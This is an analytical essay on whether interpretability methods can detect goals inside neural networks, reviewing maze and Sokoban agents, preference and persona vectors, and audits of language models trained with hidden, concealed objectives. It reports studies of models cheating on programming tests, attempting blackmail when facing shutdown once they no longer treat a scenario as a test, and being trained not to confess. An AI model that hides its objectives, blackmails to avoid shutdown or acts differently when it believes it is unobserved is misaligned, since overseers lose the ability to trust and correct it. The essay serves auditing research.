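An auditor can accept much of this. If she also scanned the speaker's brain at idle moments, she would find the module when it is inside the brain. When it is outside, the example supports the view that what someone is doing can depend on their community, as Wittgenstein held about going by a signpost. But the shortcuts determine what the speaker says next. If they led the speaker to break a rule, knowing the rule wouldn't help anyone predict it. Finding the shortcuts is therefore more urgent for an auditor who is worried about what a system will do.

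Cappelen and Dever argue that internal evidence isn't sufficient because researchers supply the labels used to interpret it. Researchers sometimes work out which image would activate a unit most strongly, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is just an arrangement of pixels that the researchers call a snout. Cappelen and Dever also imagine discovering that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. The pattern's shape wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

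Steering, which means changing a network's internal state to see how its behavior changes, provides a partial reply. If scientists changed the pattern of a person's neurons to the shape of Brazil, we wouldn't expect the person to start thinking about Brazil. But when Nanda and colleagues changed a network's representation of a square from "yours" to "mine", the network started predicting moves for the new board. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reply more generally, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that an explanation of a network should match its activations at each layer, not just its outputs. Researchers can then judge whether an explanation is right or wrong by comparing it with those activations.

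A formula can match every step of a program without determining what the steps are about. The formula 0.8v > s matches the toy bidding program exactly, whether v is the value of a painting or the temperature of an oven. Cappelen and Dever are right that a label needs further support, but they allow that internal evidence combined with philosophical argument could provide it. Their position is much weaker than the title of their discussion, "Why Mechanistic Interpretability Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs", suggests.

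Friedman and Duede mainly worry that the usual internal evidence can't distinguish attitudes that are nearly alike. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. In court, she reasons from his innocence and avoids contradicting it, much as she would if she believed it. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she says outside court, or whether she would lend him money. Beliefs stay much the same across situations and respond to evidence, while what people accept varies with what is at stake. A probe that detects whether a model is treating a sentence as true wouldn't show whether the model believes the sentence or only accepts it.

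They therefore recommend starting with behaviour across many contexts and using internal tools alongside it. One of their examples is research on fish that generate electric fields to find objects in the dark. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that signals from prey cover a much smaller area. When they tested these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For a language model, researchers could vary the training, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

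This is sensible advice, but observing more behaviour won't always settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of what an agent would do fits any goal unless we assume something about how the agent pursues its goals. Friedman and Duede also recognise that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, which would give the auditor a good reason to look inside the model for a representation that it is being tested. She could also train probes on examples in which the stakes vary, although Friedman and Duede note that designing such a dataset would be a research project in itself.

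A researcher could combine these approaches to study a purchasing agent that seems to want to save money. Suppose she has found a state that is active when the agent compares prices, and steering this state makes the agent choose cheaper suppliers. She could then remove the instruction to save money, raise the cost of a bad purchase, or tell the agent that the company is closing and no longer cares what it spends. If the state stopped affecting the agent's choices as soon as the instruction was removed, the agent was probably only complying with the instruction. If the agent kept looking for lower prices after being told that the company no longer cared, and weakening the state made it stop, she would have much better evidence that the goal was the agent's own.

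## Experiments that looked for goals inside networks

Researchers have run tests of this kind on game-playing networks and, more recently, on language models. Their results are easy to overstate. A state inside a network may guide what the network does, so that changing the state changes the behaviour, but showing what the state is directed at takes further evidence. Or the state may only accompany a goal, as sweating often accompanies a desire for water, in which case changing the state would not change the goal.

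### Redirecting a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

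Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided. Using only three distances, they correctly predicted which way the network would go 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even if the walking distance was the same.

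The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, there are 128 grids of activations, each 16 by 16, and in 11 of them the high activations followed the cheese around the maze. To find out whether the network used these 11 grids, the researchers replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The same-place test is an important control, because activations from another maze might have disrupted the network wherever the cheese was. Its result also shows that the grids carry a little information about something besides the cheese.

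Changing just one of the 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network to a chosen part of the maze, even past real cheese. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the cheese away, chose each square in turn as the target, and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability of taking the next step on the direct path. If a path has two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the result is √0.36 = 0.6. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

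The grids clearly guide action, but they might represent cheese, a yellow patch, or a place to go. An auditor could test the first two by drawing a yellow star in one part of the maze and grey cheese in another. If the grids marked the star and the network went to it, "yellow patch" would be the better label. That may well happen, since Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line agent usually followed colour rather than shape. But the training doesn't determine which label is right, because yellow, cheese-shaped things and rewards always came together, like the small dark things and flies in the frog's pond.

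The grids seem closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to "a place to go." When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze whose cheese was far from the corner, the network tended not to go to the marked place, just as it doesn't go to real cheese there. If the activations meant "go here," they should have had a stronger effect on where the network went. Whatever makes the network approach cheese must be in how later layers use the grids. Mini and colleagues call the grids goal representations, but an auditor who deleted them might stop the network from detecting cheese without removing its tendency to approach the cheese it detects.

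### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around an 8-by-8 grid until each is on a target. One wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, so it helps to plan ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a trained agent plans ahead. The agent had no built-in component for predicting the results of its moves.

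The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that counts rare answers as heavily as common ones. They also trained probes on the board itself instead of the agent's activations. Those did far worse, so the successful probes weren't just solving the puzzle themselves, which they could hardly have done with only 160 parameters each.

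When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, a short route appeared first, but a longer one replaced it because the short one wasn't feasible. By altering these representations, the researchers could also steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

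This intervention shows that the plan guides action. The probes' labels are also much harder to dispute than "rich" or "winning", because anyone who watches the rest of the game can check which way a box moved.

However, the probes tested only for the agent's plans, not for the goal those plans served. The agent sometimes switched a box from one target to another, which suggests that it was aiming at a solved board rather than a particular arrangement of boxes. That fits the behaviorist sense of wanting, in which the goal stays fixed while the route changes. To find the internal state that keeps the goal fixed, researchers would have to find what makes the agent choose one plan over another, and then change it so that the agent planned for something else.

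### From choices to a preference vector

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for scores, or utilities, that would account for the choices. They concluded that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and that this coherence amounts to an emergent value system.

Their kind of analysis gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is then

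P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the two averages differ by one and the square root is also one, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every utility would change nothing. The scores can't show whether a model likes both outcomes or dislikes both.

Critics have since asked how much these utilities explain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes repeating the procedure with seven models and four subjects, such as animals and countries. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, so the preferences were consistent. But the study also reports a gap between utility and behaviour, with preferences that don't become incentives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's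 deployment context changes how it ranks countries. This casts doubt on the claim that a model has one set of exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one country it would trade for a life in another.

A model may have preferences even if its choices change with context, since people's choices also vary with their role. A judge may be stricter in court than at home. But if a ranking predicts only how a model answers a questionnaire, we can't tell from it what produces the answers.

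Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for what produces a model's preferences. They gave pairs of tasks to two open models, Gemma and Qwen, asked which task each model would do, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations as it finished reading the task. They call the probe's weights a preference vector. On tasks outside the training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left whole topics out of training, the correlations on those topics were still 0.83 and 0.87.

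The obvious worry is that the probe recognised kinds of task, and not how much the model favoured them. A probe that had learned "poems score high, tax forms score low" could do quite well. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on a text encoder, a network that represents what a text is about but doesn't choose between tasks. This did less well. A better test came from instructing Gemma to play an evil character. The researchers compared the probes' scores for 500 harmful tasks with their scores for harmless tasks on the same topics:

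| Probe | Harmful minus harmless, default assistant | Harmful minus harmless, evil character |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's own activations changed sign. Its score followed what the model favoured at the time, even though the task texts were the same.

Finally, they steered Gemma by adding the vector to its activations on the words of one task and subtracting it from those on the words of the other. When the change was 6 per cent of the activations' usual size, the probability of choosing the favoured task was about 0.99. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 0.01. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

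Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding an attitude. The vector's effect on choice suggests that it reflects the model's own evaluation of a task, not just knowledge of what others value. But the vector isn't a desire for anything in particular. It can apply to any task, and the task's wording determines what is being evaluated.

There are also reasons to doubt that "preference" is the right word. The probe scores true statements higher than false ones, so it may respond to something broader, such as what is fitting to say in the circumstances. Gilg and colleagues considered whether the vector tracks obedience to the character's instructions, but noted that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against those instructions. Their models were also choosing which task to do, and someone can prefer writing about a flood to writing about a tax form without wanting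 a flood.

### Whether a trait is a goal

If one model can play a helpful assistant and an evil character, perhaps an auditor should look for the character before looking for its goals. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way of doing this in *Persona Vectors*. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method begins with a description of a trait in ordinary language. From this, an automatic procedure produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without it, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages:

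v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Researchers can monitor how far a model's activations lie in this direction, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait.

A trait that responds to steering is a state that guides action, but it needn't be a goal, which is an outcome that a system is organised to bring about. For example, cheerfulness affects how a shop assistant tries to sell a coat, but a gloomy assistant may be trying to sell the same coat, and someone can be cheerful without trying to sell anything.

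Some traits are harder to classify. A sycophantic model might have the goal of pleasing its user, or just a habit of agreeing. An auditor could test this by talking to the model as a user who plainly hates flattery. A model with the goal of pleasing should start to disagree, or at least flatter more subtly, while a model with only the habit should keep agreeing. Subtracting the vector wouldn't distinguish the two if it stopped the flattery in both cases.

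Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that characters with different traits may use some of the same machinery to favour different things. The preference vector they found in the default assistant also changed the choices of the other characters they tested, and in open-ended conversation it seemed to make the evil character more evil. It weakly predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. The assistant's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil character's, so the vector wasn't just tracking what the assistant preferred. An auditor who had studied only the assistant and labelled the vector "wants to be helpful" would have been badly wrong about the evil character.

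### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. Developers often train language models using reward models, which are networks that score the model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models share certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. They then challenged four teams who had not been told the goal to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

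That count doesn't show that the teams read the objective from the model's internal structure. An auditor might also find it in the training data, or infer it from how often the model adds chocolate to recipes. More recent studies of the same model better isolate what can be learned from its activations.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues examined it with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any layer of a model, the lens estimates which words the activations there make the model more likely to say, either now or later. It starts from the matrix

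J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activation at that layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer, and the fraction measures how much a small change in one would change the other. The researchers average over a thousand texts, so that J reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say and not what it happens to say in one conversation. They multiply an activation by J, convert the result into scores for every word or word fragment the model can produce, and read the top of the list.

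The researchers gave the model ordinary prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" and a request for a banana bread recipe, and applied the lens just before it answered. "Reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words, even for the multiplication. Neither word ever appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older method that doesn't correct for differences between layers, did not detect either word in the model that had the objective.

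The comparison with the other version makes it very likely that the words came from the special training. But this is only correlational evidence of a goal. The model had learned a good deal about reward models and their biases, and it could represent them without pursuing them, just as a person who has read a long book about bribery may think about bribes without wanting one. To show that these representations guide the model, researchers would have to remove them and check whether it stopped putting chocolate in recipes.

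Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments gives more reason for this caution. They studied a model at four stages of training. Its developers had trained it on documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then on such tasks until it cheated often, and then given it safety training. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the answer. It found almost none before the training on documents but many after it, when the model had not yet practised cheating. Practice strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so the words carry some information about the model's disposition. But an auditor who saw them just after the training on documents could not have told whether they reflected an intention to deceive or what the model had read about deception.

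Gurnee and colleagues learned more when they removed representations. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs. When the researchers suppressed the representations of words such as "fictional" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent.

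This intervention revealed a state that guides action, but the state is much more like a belief than a goal. The model behaved differently because it stopped treating the scenario as a test. In most of the altered runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so the belief was only part of what held it back. The result also does not show that the model wanted to survive, since the researchers did not remove "survival" and "threat", which also appeared in the lens.

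They also found a preference that seemed to have no effect on what the model said. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", a sign of objection, appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. When they made it begin with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it almost always corrected itself or stopped.

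A training experiment came closer to showing that such representations can control a model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty when someone interrupted it to ask, then tested it without interrupting. In a test where it had to report on work that included a faked software bug, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed representations of words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. The same suppression had no effect on the untrained version, which suggests that the procedure doesn't simply make any model less honest.

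The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single word or word fragment. Its output is a list without grammar, so it doesn't show how the concepts fit together into a proposition. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised bad habit might operate without appearing in the lens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports reproducing the main findings on an open model. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

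### Translating activations into sentences

Two recent methods produce sentences, which would help an auditor more than lists of words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, including questions unlike those in its training. An auditor could ask this oracle what the other model is trying to do.

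It would be hard to know where an oracle's answer came from, because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle can often reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. If a purchasing agent's instructions say "save money" and an oracle reports that the agent wants to save money, the oracle may only have recovered the instructions, which the auditor could have read for herself. She could check by comparing the oracle with a model given the text but not the activations. The oracle would be most useful when the two disagreed and further tests proved the oracle right.

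Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a passage of text. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild h. The researchers train both to reduce the error, and measure their success as

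1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that using the text removes 70 per cent of the error from guessing the mean every time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers use this indirect test because they can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate. But an inaccurate explanation could still produce a good reconstruction. If the verbalizer wrote "money" wherever it would otherwise have written "points", and the reconstructor learned to read "money" as "points", it would reconstruct the activations just as well. The training prevents this by starting both models as copies of a language model, teaching them to work with summaries in ordinary English, and penalizing writing that drifts too far.

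Explanations can also get details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer might name a particular king when the text had mentioned only his dynasty. The theme is usually right even when the detail isn't, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training doesn't reduce the rate of false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that under the standard method, explanations become more useful for predicting behaviour while unsupported details increase, and proposes a different training signal that curbs the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can make explanations worse for some kinds of audit. Wrong details matter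 to an auditor looking for goals, because an explanation with the right theme could still get the attitude wrong.

The best evidence for these explanations comes from using them to predict something else. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the line that would end with one. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words in the explanation, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. So the activation contained something that helped guide the writing, and the explanation had correctly described the coming rhyme. This is a goal only in a limited sense, since it lasts for one line of verse, but few of the other experiments identified both a state that guided the model and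 what that state was directed at.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents use the method to audit the model with the hidden objective. These agents found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the data that had instilled the objective, and the verbalizer hadn't been trained on that data either. This supports reading goals from activations more strongly than the original teams' success does, although the agents could still talk to the model and follow up on leads from the explanations.

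### Comparing tools on planted behaviours

Testing a tool on one model with one hidden objective can't show how well it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the rest on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that also penalised confessions.

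An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of every investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. These were some of its success rates across all the models:

| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
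| Conversation, plus a helper that forces varied openings on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that gives the model varied texts to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Tools that do were most useful on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the harsher training, they made the investigator slightly less successful on average. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because it often led models to confess to faults they didn't have.

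Still, the investigator sometimes used internal tools to find behaviour it had missed in conversation. One model opposed AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features concerning regulation and criticism of governments, asked about those subjects and succeeded 8 times. With an activation oracle, it succeeded 14 times. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that don't look inside the model, so finding the behaviour didn't require internal access.

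A tool can also get a poor result even when it finds relevant evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator did not work out what these features implied, and asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence, so these rates depend on both the tool and the investigator using it.

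*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. The more a model tended to mention its bias in its written reasoning, the more successful an AI auditor was at finding the bias without internal tools (correlation 0.79). Internal tools are therefore most needed for models that act on a bias without mentioning it, and a benchmark of models that mention their biases would be a poor test of the tools for this purpose.

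Most of the behaviours in these benchmarks are also not clearly goals. A model that becomes peppier as a conversation goes on may not be trying to achieve anything. Favouring Russia's interests looks more like a goal, and one that depends on institutions, since those interests would not exist without a Russian state.

### What a planted goal can test

In each of these audits, the people who built the test already knew the goal. They planted it so that they could tell whether the auditors had found it. The auditors usually started without knowing the goal, but the builders had described it in words and used that description to decide what counted as success.

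The description can also influence the experiment much earlier. Gurnee and colleagues counted appearances of "reward" and "bias" because they knew that the model had learned to satisfy biased reward models. Without that knowledge, they would have had to pick those two words out of lists of mostly unremarkable ones, such as "assistant" and "chat". Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models for developing tools, and improved the tools by checking whether the outputs were informative about behaviours they had planted. Both are reasonable ways to test a method, but they make it easier to find a goal that resembles those the researchers had in mind.

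Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a goal that arose gradually might be more spread out. A planted goal also starts as a written sentence. If researchers train a model on documents describing the model as wanting money, and a verbalizer then produces "money", the method may have recovered only a word from those documents.

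The closest thing to a discovery in these studies came from an unplanned fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations of the activations, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. They then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in a foreign language. These examples were evidence that didn't depend on the explanations. But the researchers had seen the strange answers before they looked inside the model, and they found a mistaken belief about the user and its cause, rather than a goal.

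Discovering an unknown goal would be harder. An auditor would have to identify what a system was aiming at before anyone had noticed it in the system's behaviour or had a word for it. She could then predict what the system would do in untried situations, and someone else could test her predictions. Present benchmarks don't test this. They show only that auditors can sometimes recognise a goal that people have already described.
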